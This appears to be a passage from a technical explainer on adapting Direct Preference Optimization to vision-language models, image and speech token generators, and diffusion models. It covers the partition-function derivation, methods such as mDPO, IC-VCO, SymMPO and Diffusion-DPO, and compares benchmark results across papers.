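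### Both outputs must answer the same input

DPO's loss can stay the same because it requires only that both outputs in a pair respond to the same input and that the model assign each output a computable log-probability or a usable substitute.

The partition function Z(x) cancels because both responses share an input. An image in the prompt is part of that input, so it must be the same for both responses.

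Suppose photo A is clear and every answer about it has a reward of 5, while photo B is blurred and every answer about it has a reward of 1. All the answers about a given photo are equally good, so the best policy is the reference model, and every implicit reward is zero. If a dataset pairs an answer about A with an answer about B, the true gap in reward is 4, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the answer about A. Under the best policy, the gap in implicit reward is 0, which implies 50%. The missing 4 is the difference between the two values of $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 5 for photo A and 1 for photo B.

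DPO would train the model to close this gap by making the answer about A more probable and the answer about B less probable, although neither is better or worse than other answers about the same photo. The record formats of OpenAI, Amazon and Together AI prevent this mistake because each record has only one input. A developer who builds pairs from individually rated outputs has to check that both outputs respond to the same input. For example, two captions that people scored separately make a valid pair only if they describe the same picture.

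### Each output must have a log-probability

The loss uses four log-probabilities, and gradient descent has to be able to pass derivatives through the policy's two.

The calculation is the same when the prompt includes images. A vision-language model turns a picture into vectors that take up positions in the prompt, much as words do. In OpenAI's image fine-tuning, a picture at low detail counts as 85 tokens. The model doesn't have to predict those positions, so the sum still runs only over the tokens of the response. The log-probabilities of −42 and −40 in the worked example could have come from two answers to a question about a photo.

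Some models also generate images or speech as sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The sum over tokens is then exact, as it is for text, though the sequences can be long.

Other models output continuous values, such as the brightness of each pixel. A single image then has a probability density instead of a probability, and the partition function becomes an integral:

$$Z(x) = \int \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, dy$$

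The normalizing term still depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as before. The reference model also removes a problem with units. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides the density by 255 for every pixel value, which would greatly change the log-density of a large image. Both models' densities change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, so they would not have this protection.

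The DPO loss is harder to apply to diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it in many steps, and many different sequences of steps can end in the same image. Calculating the exact density of an image would mean combining all of these sequences, which takes too much computation to do during training. Researchers therefore replace the log-probability with a quantity, described in a later section, based on how accurately each model predicts the noise.

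| Input and output | What both outputs share | Log-probability of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | The prompt | Exact sum over the response's tokens |
| Text and images to text | The question and the images | Exact sum over the response's tokens |
| Text to image or speech tokens | The description, or the words to speak | Exact sum over the generated tokens |
| Text to an image by diffusion | The description | Too expensive to compute exactly; training uses a substitute based on noise prediction |

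## Images in the prompt

To train a vision-language model with DPO, developers add the image $m$ to the input of every probability in the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m, x)}\right)$$

The partition function, now $Z(m,x)$, still cancels because both responses share the image and the question.

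In *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this version of DPO to improve how a model reads pictures of text. Turning a long document into page images cuts the number of tokens by a factor of about 2.5, but models understand the images less well than the text. On VTCBench, a test of long-document skills, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6 with text and 35.1 with page images. The researchers had the model answer questions from each version, then used the answer from the text as the chosen response and the answer from the images as the rejected one. During training, the model scored both responses with the document shown only as images. Training raised its VTCBench score with images to 53.8. The training tasks were much like those in VTCBench, and gains on less similar tests were smaller, such as a rise from 88.7 to 90.2 on school mathematics problems.

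### Ranking a pair from its wording alone

In many other datasets, the model can lower the loss without using the image. Suppose a photo shows a man reading on a bench, and the prompt asks for a description. The chosen response is "A man is reading a newspaper on a bench." The rejected one adds "with a dog at his feet", but there is no dog in the photo. The label depends on the photo, but if the rejected responses in the dataset usually mention more objects, the model can learn to mention fewer objects whatever the photo shows.

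Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference between two responses into what it would be without the image and what the image adds:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi(y_l \mid m,x)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid m,x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{image}}$$

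The same split applies to the reference model, so the gap between DPO's two log-ratios also has a wording part and an image part. DPO's loss depends only on their sum. With β at 0.1, increasing either part by 10 while the other stays fixed raises the margin from 0 to 1 and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.313.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in *MDPO* by training two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, with DPO on the same 10,000 preference pairs, one with the images and one without. They tested both models on MMHalBench, a 96-question benchmark that measures hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. The model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

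So DPO's gain in this experiment did not depend on the images. The gain was small to begin with, from 2.11 to 2.28, and using more pairs didn't make it larger. Wang and colleagues' modified method, mDPO, did much better with the same data:

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench hallucination rate | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
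| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| … with DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| … with mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| … with DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| … with mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Object HalBench and AMBER measure how many of a model's image descriptions mention something that isn't in the image. Coverage is the share of the objects in an image that the description mentions.

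Plain DPO raised LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 57% to 65%. That is only about eight more questions out of 96, which could be chance, and the rate fell on Object HalBench. The evidence that mDPO improves on DPO is more convincing, because mDPO had lower hallucination rates on all three tests with both models. Experts who compared Bunny's answers on MMHalBench rated mDPO's as better or equally good in 89% of cases.

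About half of Bunny's improvement over DPO on MMHalBench came from questions with a false premise about the image, one of the benchmark's eight question types. The average score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This fits the diagnosis that DPO can leave a model relying on the question alone, since such a model will tend to accept the premise.

### The image comparison and the anchor

mDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss. The image comparison keeps the question and the chosen response the same and changes the image:

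$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m', x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m', x)}\right)$$

Here $m'$ is a random crop covering less than 20% of the original image. The crop usually lacks some of what the response describes, so the response should be less probable with it. If training makes the response more probable by the same factor with both images, the two log-ratios rise equally and this term stays at 0.693. The term falls below that only if the log-ratio is higher with the original image than with the crop.

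When Wang and colleagues used random images as the worse images, Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7%, compared with 27.0% when they used crops. They suggest that a random image is too easy to tell apart from the right one, so the model learns little about details.

The other added term is the anchor:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, x)} - \delta\right)$$

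With δ at its default of 0, the anchor pushes the chosen response's implicit reward above zero, which counteracts likelihood displacement. In the worked example, the chosen response starts at −42. If training moves the two responses to −41 and −45, the anchor adds 0.644 to the DPO loss, for a total of 1.081. If they move to −47 and −60, it adds 0.974, for a total of 1.175. The total is therefore higher in the second case, where the chosen response has lost probability, even though the DPO loss alone is lower there. The anchor's push weakens as the chosen response becomes more probable, while an SFT term keeps pushing equally hard.

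On MMHalBench, adding only the anchor to DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.28 to 2.36, and adding only the image comparison raised it to 2.50. Adding both raised it to 2.96, a gain more than twice the sum of the separate gains. One possible reason is that the image comparison, like DPO, depends only on a difference. The model can satisfy it by making the response less probable with both images, as long as the probability falls further with the crop. The anchor discourages the model from lowering the response's probability in this way.

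### When the images differ, Z does not cancel

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, object that the image comparison does not follow from DPO's derivation. The two images have different partition functions, so the probability that response $y$ suits image $m$ better than image $m'$ is

$$\sigma\left(\hat{r}_\theta(m,x,y) - \hat{r}_\theta(m',x,y) + \beta \log \frac{Z(m,x)}{Z(m',x)}\right)$$

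mDPO leaves out the last term. Suppose β is 0.1, the two implicit rewards are equal, and $\log Z$ is higher by 5 for the original image. The missing term is then 0.5, and the true probability is 0.62 instead of 0.50. A difference of 5 is easy to imagine. It arises if every possible response has a reward 0.5 higher with the original image than with the crop. Developers can't correct for the term directly, because each Z is a sum over all possible responses.

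Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, raised the same objection a year earlier and worked out how the omission affects training. Z does not depend on the policy's weights, so the missing term is a constant $c$ for each pair of images. With $u$ for the difference between the two implicit rewards, the correct gradient is

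$$-\sigma(-(u+c))\,\nabla_\theta u$$

and mDPO uses $-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$. The direction is the same for each pair, and only the weight differs. At the start of training, when $u$ is 0, a $c$ of 0.5 gives a correct weight of 0.378, while mDPO uses 0.5. If $c$ were 3, the correct weight would be 0.047, and mDPO's would be about ten times too large.

Liu, Song and colleagues see this omission as a flaw, because training then gives some images too much weight and others too little. But their calculation is also the best argument for keeping the image comparison, because it shows that every pair still makes the response more probable with the right image relative to the wrong one. The omission loses the link to the RLHF objective and the correct balance between pairs. SimPO and ORPO also lack that link, and people still use them. The image comparison needs no partition function when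 it is treated as a contrastive loss, which trains a model to tell matching inputs from mismatched ones. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) derives the ordinary DPO loss by cancelling Z, and still presents the comparison across images as a way to make responses depend on what the image shows.

Deng and colleagues tried to measure how much comparing across images hurts performance. Using pairs of similar images, each image with its own correct response, they trained one model to compare the two responses to the same image and another to compare the same response across the two images. The second model scored 1.97 points lower on average with one set of pairs and 0.56 lower with another.

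This is some evidence against the older objective, but it does not isolate the effect of the missing term. If both runs used each pair in both directions, as Deng and colleagues' method does, their first gradient step would be identical. Each run would raise the probability of each response given its own image and lower it given the wrong one. The runs would differ later because the pairs' weights change, and those weights depend on how the loss groups the four log-ratios. A clean test would put the missing term back, but nobody can do that exactly.

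### Both images in one prompt

Deng and colleagues' remedy, IC-VCO, puts both images in the prompt and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The chosen response is correct for the image named in the instruction, and the rejected response is correct for the other one. Both responses now have the same input, so Z cancels. The method also trains on the reverse case and randomizes the order of the images.

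People usually ask about one image at a time, so IC-VCO also includes ordinary DPO with a single image. Another term trains the model to rank the two responses as confidently with one image as with two, but only when it ranks them correctly with two. IC-VCO also keeps an anchor for the chosen response.

The researchers also changed the images. Earlier datasets often paired a photo with a synthetic image generated from a description, which could differ in style, lighting and background. A model could reject such an image without checking the detail that mattered. Deng and colleagues used an image-editing model to change one detail of the original photo and then rewrote the response to match, which gave them 19,453 sets. They compared several methods using both kinds of image and averaged the results over five benchmarks of hallucination and visual perception:

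| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 7B, synthetic images | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 7B, edited images | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, synthetic images | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO had the highest average in every setting. Its lead over the best competing method was about 1.2 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, but less than half a point on LLaVA-OneVision. With edited images, plain DPO gained 3.6 points on LLaVA-OneVision, compared with 4.4 for IC-VCO.

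mDPO beat plain DPO in all four settings despite the mismatch, which supports the practical case for the image comparison. But the anchor may account for part of that lead. Removing the anchor from IC-VCO cost 2.2 points, compared with 0.3 for removing the term that links the one-image and two-image versions.

The gains were also uneven. Training with edited images lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's accuracy on AMBER's questions about relations between objects from 74.5% to 70.5%, while plain DPO raised it to 76.2%. Deng and colleagues point out that only 828 of their edits changed a relation.

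### Repairs that keep one image per comparison

SymMPO, a method proposed by Liu, Song and colleagues, avoids the mismatch without a two-image prompt. It starts with two similar photos and a correct response to each. With either photo in the prompt, the model trains to prefer that photo's response over the other. Each comparison uses only one image, so Z cancels.

This design also removes the reward for judging by wording. Suppose the model learns to favour one of the two responses whatever the image, and the gap between the log-ratios is 10. With β at 0.1, the margin is 1 in one comparison and −1 in the other. The losses are 0.313 and 1.313, which total 1.626, more than the 1.386 at the start of training. The model can reduce both losses only by using the images.

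Liu, Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 images and questions. The model's MMHalBench score rose from 2.26 before training to 2.44 with DPO, 2.71 with mDPO and 2.89 with SymMPO. On Object HalBench, though, DPO had the lowest hallucination rate: 12.9%, against 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. The researchers suspect the cause is their training data, which they built from automatic captions that leave out fine details. DPO's pairs relied on the same kind of captions, so this doesn't fully explain why DPO did better.

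The anchor also mattered in SymMPO. Removing it lowered the MMHalBench score to 2.39, slightly below the 2.53 scored without the symmetric comparisons.

*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park et al., 2026) examined whether models use a helpful caption placed in the prompt next to the image. A model that uses the caption should prefer the chosen response more strongly when the caption is there, so Ko and colleagues subtracted the preference margin without the caption from the margin with it. After training with DPO, SimPO or a version of DPO that corrects for length, the difference was close to zero for most pairs. Models with a larger difference tended to hallucinate less.

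This is weaker evidence of neglect than Wang and colleagues' experiment, because the image stayed in the prompt and a model that reads the image well needs a caption less.

C²-DPO adds a loss that rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it, and it also applies ordinary DPO to the prompt without the caption. Each margin compares two responses to the same input, so that input's Z cancels. On Object HalBench, DPO on the captioned prompts gave hallucination rates of 2.5% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 5.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and C²-DPO lowered these to 1.6% and 4.8%. The test is usually run on 300 descriptions, in which case each improvement amounts to about three descriptions. The captions themselves made a much larger difference, since DPO without them left LLaVA's rate at 27.4%.

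### What the hallucination tests miss

Feng and colleagues' method, PEA-DPO, returns to comparing one response across two images but selects the worse image more carefully. It makes 30 versions of the original image, each with a random 9% hidden, and keeps the one least similar to the original according to CLIP, an image-recognition model, because that version has probably lost something important.

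The version they tested also drops the reference model. It averages log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, and requires a set gap between the two responses and between the two images. Without a reference model, the loss is explicitly contrastive, with no implicit reward and no Z to cancel, so Deng and colleagues' objection does not apply.

PEA-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHalBench score from 2.11 to 3.02 and cut its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 53.6% to 4.3%. These are among the best results for this model, but most of the other methods used different data, so the comparison is rough. RLAIF-V, an earlier DPO-based method whose preference data Feng and colleagues reused, had already reached 3.00 on MMHalBench, but its hallucination rate on Object HalBench was higher, at 16.0%.

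LLaVA's coverage on AMBER also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7%, so its descriptions included fewer of the objects in the images. Bunny's coverage fell by more after mDPO, from 75.6% to 67.4%. A model can lower its hallucination rate simply by producing shorter descriptions. If each object in a description has a 5% chance of being wrong, a description with five objects has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty objects has a 64% chance.

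The hallucination rate can be misleading when models differ in how much they describe. In Feng and colleagues' tests on AMBER, 75.1% of descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2025, contained a hallucination, compared with 36.4% for the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B. But Gemini also covered 78.0% of the objects, compared with LLaVA's 51.0%. To check whether PEA-DPO had simply made answers less informative, Feng and colleagues measured the share of real objects its descriptions mentioned on Object HalBench. It was 52.3%, between the 43.3% and 54.5% of two strong competing methods, so short answers are unlikely to explain PEA-DPO's whole lead over them.

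Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same test. Before any preference training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.11 on MMHalBench in one paper, 2.19 in another and 2.26 in a third. With a different GPT model as the judge, it scored 2.78, which is higher than its score after mDPO training in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### How much depends on the pairs

Plain DPO's results vary so much between studies that the choice of pairs may matter more than the repairs. The table shows hallucination rates on Object HalBench for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

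| Study | Before training | Plain DPO | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (mDPO) | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
| Ko and colleagues (C²-DPO) | 52.7% | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| Liu, Song and colleagues (SymMPO) | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.5% |

All three studies used the same model and DPO loss, and the model had similar rates before training. The studies differed in their preference data and training settings. The best plain DPO result is far better than Wang and colleagues' mDPO result.

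Plain DPO can also beat mDPO when both use the same pairs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models on about 5,000 examples in which people had marked and corrected the wrong parts of a response. They averaged the percentage improvement over five benchmarks:

| Model | DPO | mDPO | Several wrong images per example |
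|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +21.1% | +0.2% | +30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +3.9% | −1.2% | +5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +13.1% | +10.5% | +19.9% |

The last column shows Li and colleagues' own method, which ranks the right image above three wrong ones at once. It has the same mismatch as mDPO, because each image has its own Z, but it did best with all three models. This further supports treating the image comparison as a useful contrastive loss.

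mDPO may have done badly here partly because of β. Li and colleagues kept mDPO's original value of 0.1, but their own method worked best between 0.45 and 0.75 and did worse at 0.1. The data may also have suited plain DPO. When two responses differ mainly in corrected visual details, their wording gives fewer clues to the label, and the model has more reason to use the image.

Carelessly selected preference pairs can make a strong model worse. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and built preference pairs from them in two ways. One method used only the outcome of each response, while the other used a checklist written for each question, which a judge model applied point by point. Under the checklist method, a chosen response had to meet nearly all the essential points, and a rejected one had to miss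 at least one completely or two partly.

Before this training, the model averaged 81.1 on three tests of diagrams, charts and multi-step reasoning. Training on pairs selected by outcome lowered the average to 75.8, and training on pairs selected with the checklists raised it to 82.7. A response can misread a chart and still reach the right answer, and selecting by outcome would count it as a good example.

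## Images, speech and video as outputs

DPO's loss works almost unchanged for models that generate images or speech as tokens. Most leading image generators use diffusion instead, and adapting DPO to them takes more work.

### Images and speech as tokens

An image tokenizer divides a picture into small patches and replaces each patch with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The picture becomes a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and a decoder can turn them back into pixels. A model that predicts these tokens assigns a probability to each one, so the log-probability of a picture is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, as it is for text.

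*Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (2025) describes DPO training of Show-o, a single network that handles text and images. The researchers had already collected generated images, labeled "yes" or "no" for quality, to train a reward model. For each of about 13,000 prompts, they tried to pair a random "yes" image with a random "no" image. This gave about 10,000 pairs, presumably because some prompts had only good or only bad images. One pass at ten pairs per step took about 1,000 steps. The researchers used the same DPO loss as for text, because Show-o learns image tokens with the same cross-entropy loss that language models use.

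Unlike most text models, Show-o fills in hidden image tokens over several rounds instead of strictly in order, so a token's probability depends on which other tokens are visible at the time. Adding up the token log-probabilities gives the exact log-probability of the whole output only for models that generate one token after another.

Speech can work the same way. Suppose a text-to-speech model generates 25 tokens per second of audio and produces two readings of one sentence. One lasts six seconds and includes every word, and the other lasts five seconds and skips a word. Their log-probabilities are sums over 150 and 125 tokens, and DPO can train on the pair as it would on two written answers. A speech recognizer could pick the better reading automatically by comparing its transcript with the sentence. But DPO's problem with length would also affect pace, because if the better readings in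 a dataset are usually slower, the model can lower the loss just by talking more slowly.

Some models with "image tokens" can't use DPO in the form written for text. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that predicts text tokens one at a time but produces image tokens by diffusion. Each image token is a list of continuous numbers, not an entry in a codebook, so the model has no table of probabilities for image tokens.

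### Noising and denoising

A diffusion model learns by removing noise that its developers have added to real images. Let $x_0$ be a clean image and $\epsilon$ a set of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each value in the image. The noised image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, $T$. The network receives the noised image, the step number and the prompt $c$, and it predicts the noise. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise.

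Suppose $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, one value in the image is 0.5, and its noise is −1. The noised value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. The network receives −0.2 along with the rest of the noised image and should predict the noise, −1. If it predicts −0.9, the squared error is 0.01. A network that always predicted zero would have an average squared error of 1.

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. Most current models work on a compressed version of the image, which saves a lot of computation.

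Many newer generators use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ instead of the noise. DPO works the same way for both kinds of model, except that the velocity error replaces the noise error.

### Why a finished image has no usable probability

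Each denoising step has a known probability density, usually a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction. The density of a whole path from noise to image is therefore a product, much like the probability of a sentence:

$$\pi(x_{0:T} \mid c) = \pi(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

But countless paths end in the same image, and the density of the image is an integral over all of them:

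$$\pi(x_0 \mid c) = \int \pi(x_{0:T} \mid c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that nobody can compute this integral in practice, because every step passes through a highly nonlinear network. Ordinary diffusion training instead maximizes a lower bound on the log-density.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to calculate the density, by treating generation as the solution of a differential equation. This method takes too much computation for routine training, and gradients that pass back through the whole trajectory can vanish or explode.

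### Comparing paths instead of images

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, applies DPO to the denoising path that produces an image. In Lai and colleagues' derivation, the reward is assigned to the whole path, and the KL penalty compares the policy's paths with the reference model's. The algebra is then the same as for text, so the partition function cancels.

Both models start from the same distribution of pure noise, so that factor cancels as well. What remains is a sum over steps. Write $\Delta_t$ for the log-ratio between policy and reference at step $t$ on the preferred image's path, minus the same log-ratio on the rejected image's path. The loss for a pair is

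$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\Big]\right)$$

where the average runs over the paths that could have led to the two images.

Training on these paths still isn't practical. A dataset contains finished images without their paths, and no formula gives the paths that end at a particular image. Those paths also depend on the weights being trained, which makes the gradient noisy. Finally, a path has hundreds or thousands of steps, and both models would have to evaluate every step for both images.

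Training on one random step at a time avoids most of the computation. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. A program can therefore pick a random step, multiply that step's $\Delta_t$ by $T$, and on average get an upper bound on the loss. The bound can be loose. If a path has two steps, with $\beta\Delta_t$ equal to 1 and −1, the true margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693, but the one-step version averages the losses at margins of 2 and −2, which gives 1.127.

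Diffusion-DPO uses a cruder remedy for the missing paths, replacing the model's own paths with the noising process (Liu, Shao and colleagues, *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey). It adds noise to each finished image, exactly as in ordinary diffusion training.

With Gaussian steps, the log-ratios then turn into differences between squared errors. Let $e$ be the squared error in predicting the noise, with $w$ for the preferred image and $l$ for the rejected one:

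$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta' \big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The program picks a random noise level, adds noise to both images, and has the policy and the reference model predict that noise. The loss falls when the policy's error relative to the reference model's decreases on the preferred image or increases on the rejected one. $\beta'$ combines β with $T$ and the other constants. Lai and colleagues add the same noise to both images, which makes the comparison less random.

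### A worked case

Suppose that at some noise level the reference model's average error is 0.1200 on the preferred image and 0.1500 on the rejected one, and that $\beta'$ is 2,000.

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's error: preferred, rejected | 0.1200, 0.1500 | 0.1196, 0.1502 |
| Reference model's error: preferred, rejected | 0.1200, 0.1500 | 0.1200, 0.1500 |
| Policy minus reference: preferred, rejected | 0, 0 | −0.0004, 0.0002 |
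| Margin | 0 | 1.2 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.263 |

$\beta'$ has to be much larger than the 0.1 typical for text, partly because the changes in error are tiny. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6,000 for the larger SDXL, and 100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a variant of this loss.

### How much of the derivation survives

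| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Penalizing changes to the path instead of to the image | Upper bound on the KL penalty |
| Training on one random step | Upper bound on the loss |
| Adding noise to finished images instead of recovering their paths | Approximation |
| Turning log-ratios into squared errors | Exact for Gaussian steps, up to a weight for each noise level |
| Using the same weight at every noise level | Simplification |

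Adding noise to finished images weakens the theory the most. The two bounds guarantee that the training loss is no lower than the true loss, but after this substitution it could be higher or lower. The substitution would be exact if the model reversed the noising process perfectly. A well-trained starting model comes close to that, so the approximation is probably best early in training and worse as the policy moves away from the starting model.

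D3PO, a variant the survey also covers, saves the intermediate images as the model generates each output, then uses them for training. This preserves the actual generation path, but it works only for images the model has just made.

Lai and colleagues' last formula also leaves out the logistic function and minimizes the difference between the errors directly. Code that followed it literally would lose the weight given to each pair. Without that weight, Rafailov and colleagues' text models wrote nonsense. Published implementations keep the logistic function.

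Another objection is that the loss applies one preference at every noise level, although the early, noisy steps of generation mostly determine the layout and the late ones fill in detail. If people preferred an image because its hands looked right, training at high noise levels still pushes the model to favour that image's composition. Liu, Shao and colleagues describe several methods that let the preference vary by step, and report that this improves alignment.

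### What the scores say

Li, Xu and colleagues compared Diffusion-DPO with SFT and with their own method, DMPO, on three open image generators. The training data for most of these models was Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices between generated images. Without ties, which made up about 12% of the pairs, it has 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts. The table gives results on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts:

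| Training | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward | SD 3.5 Medium: PickScore | SD 3.5 Medium: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2066 | −0.148 | 0.2203 | 0.511 | 0.2223 | 0.979 |
| SFT | 0.2124 | 0.495 | 0.2224 | 0.583 | – | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2106 | 0.075 | 0.2256 | 0.758 | 0.2281 | 1.224 |
| DMPO | 0.2165 | 0.542 | 0.2264 | 0.856 | 0.2294 | 1.246 |

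DPO improved PickScore and ImageReward on all three models, but both scores come from networks trained to predict which image people would choose. PickScore multiplies the difference between two scores by about 100 before converting it into a probability, so SDXL's rise from 0.2203 to 0.2256 means that an image with the higher average score would be chosen about 63% of the time. PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so a model scores higher if it matches the tastes of the same users whose choices trained it. SDXL's score on a separate aesthetic measure stayed at 5.99.

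SFT on the preferred images beat DPO on SD 1.5 but lost to it on SDXL, probably because of where the images came from. An early version of SDXL and a fine-tuned SD 1.5 generated the images in Pick-a-Pic, so the preferred ones are usually better than anything plain SD 1.5 would make, and copying them helps. SDXL has less to gain from copying them, which fits the delta learning results for text.

For Stable Diffusion 3, *Linear-DPO* (2026) addresses the age of the data by replacing Pick-a-Pic with pairs that include images from newer models.

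There is less evidence from human judgments. Li, Xu and colleagues asked people to compare images for 100 prompts and say which they preferred overall, which looked better and which matched the prompt. DMPO beat every other method on all three questions. But the study covered only SD 1.5 and compared DMPO with the other methods, so it doesn't show whether people prefer SDXL's images after ordinary DPO.

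### DMPO and a result that did not repeat

Li, Xu and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, Diffusion-DPO minimizes the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the trained one. This heavily penalizes the trained policy for missing anything the ideal policy would produce, so a network with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely. Their method, Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization (DMPO), reverses the direction of the divergence, which penalizes the trained policy for producing outputs the ideal policy would rarely produce.

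In a toy test with points on a plane, the preferred data formed two clusters, with 60% of the points in one and 40% in the other. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly over the area, while DMPO concentrated its samples on the larger cluster. Li, Xu and colleagues present this as more precise alignment, but it is more precise only for the larger cluster. If the clusters represented the preferences of two groups of users, the smaller group would be worse off, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that DMPO increases diversity.

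DMPO also gives the margin a finite target, much as IPO does for text. With DMPO's setting for SD 1.5 and SDXL, the best margin is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Some of DMPO's advantage may come from this target rather than from the direction of the divergence.

DMPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO may also be smaller than it looks. Li, Xu and colleagues reported PickScores of 0.2195 for DMPO and 0.2133 for DPO on a second set of prompts, HPS V2. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had no official code for DMPO, so they wrote their own version for *Diffusion-SDPO*. On the HPS V2 prompts with SD 1.5, their version had the same PickScore as Diffusion-DPO, 0.2131, though its ImageReward was higher.

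The two papers report different results even for plain DPO. On HPS V2 prompts with SDXL, one reports that DPO raised PickScore from 0.2271 to 0.2314, while the other reports almost no change, from 0.2290 to 0.2288. Both report using officially released checkpoints where these existed, so they probably scored the same trained model, and both generated images with the same guidance and number of steps. Small differences in how people run the test can evidently account for a gain of 0.004.

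### When both images get worse

Fu, Wang and colleagues' main finding is that the margin between preferred and rejected images can grow while image quality falls. They trained SD 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, nearly five passes over Pick-a-Pic, and tracked the denoising error on the preferred and rejected images separately. The margin grew as intended, but the error rose on both. With prolonged training, the model's pictures developed oversaturated colours and strange textures.

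The worked case shows how the loss allows this. Suppose the policy's errors rise to 0.1205 on the preferred image and 0.1516 on the rejected one, which are 0.0005 and 0.0016 above the reference model's errors. The margin is then 2.2 and the loss is 0.105, lower than the earlier 0.263, even though the policy is now worse than the reference model at denoising both images.

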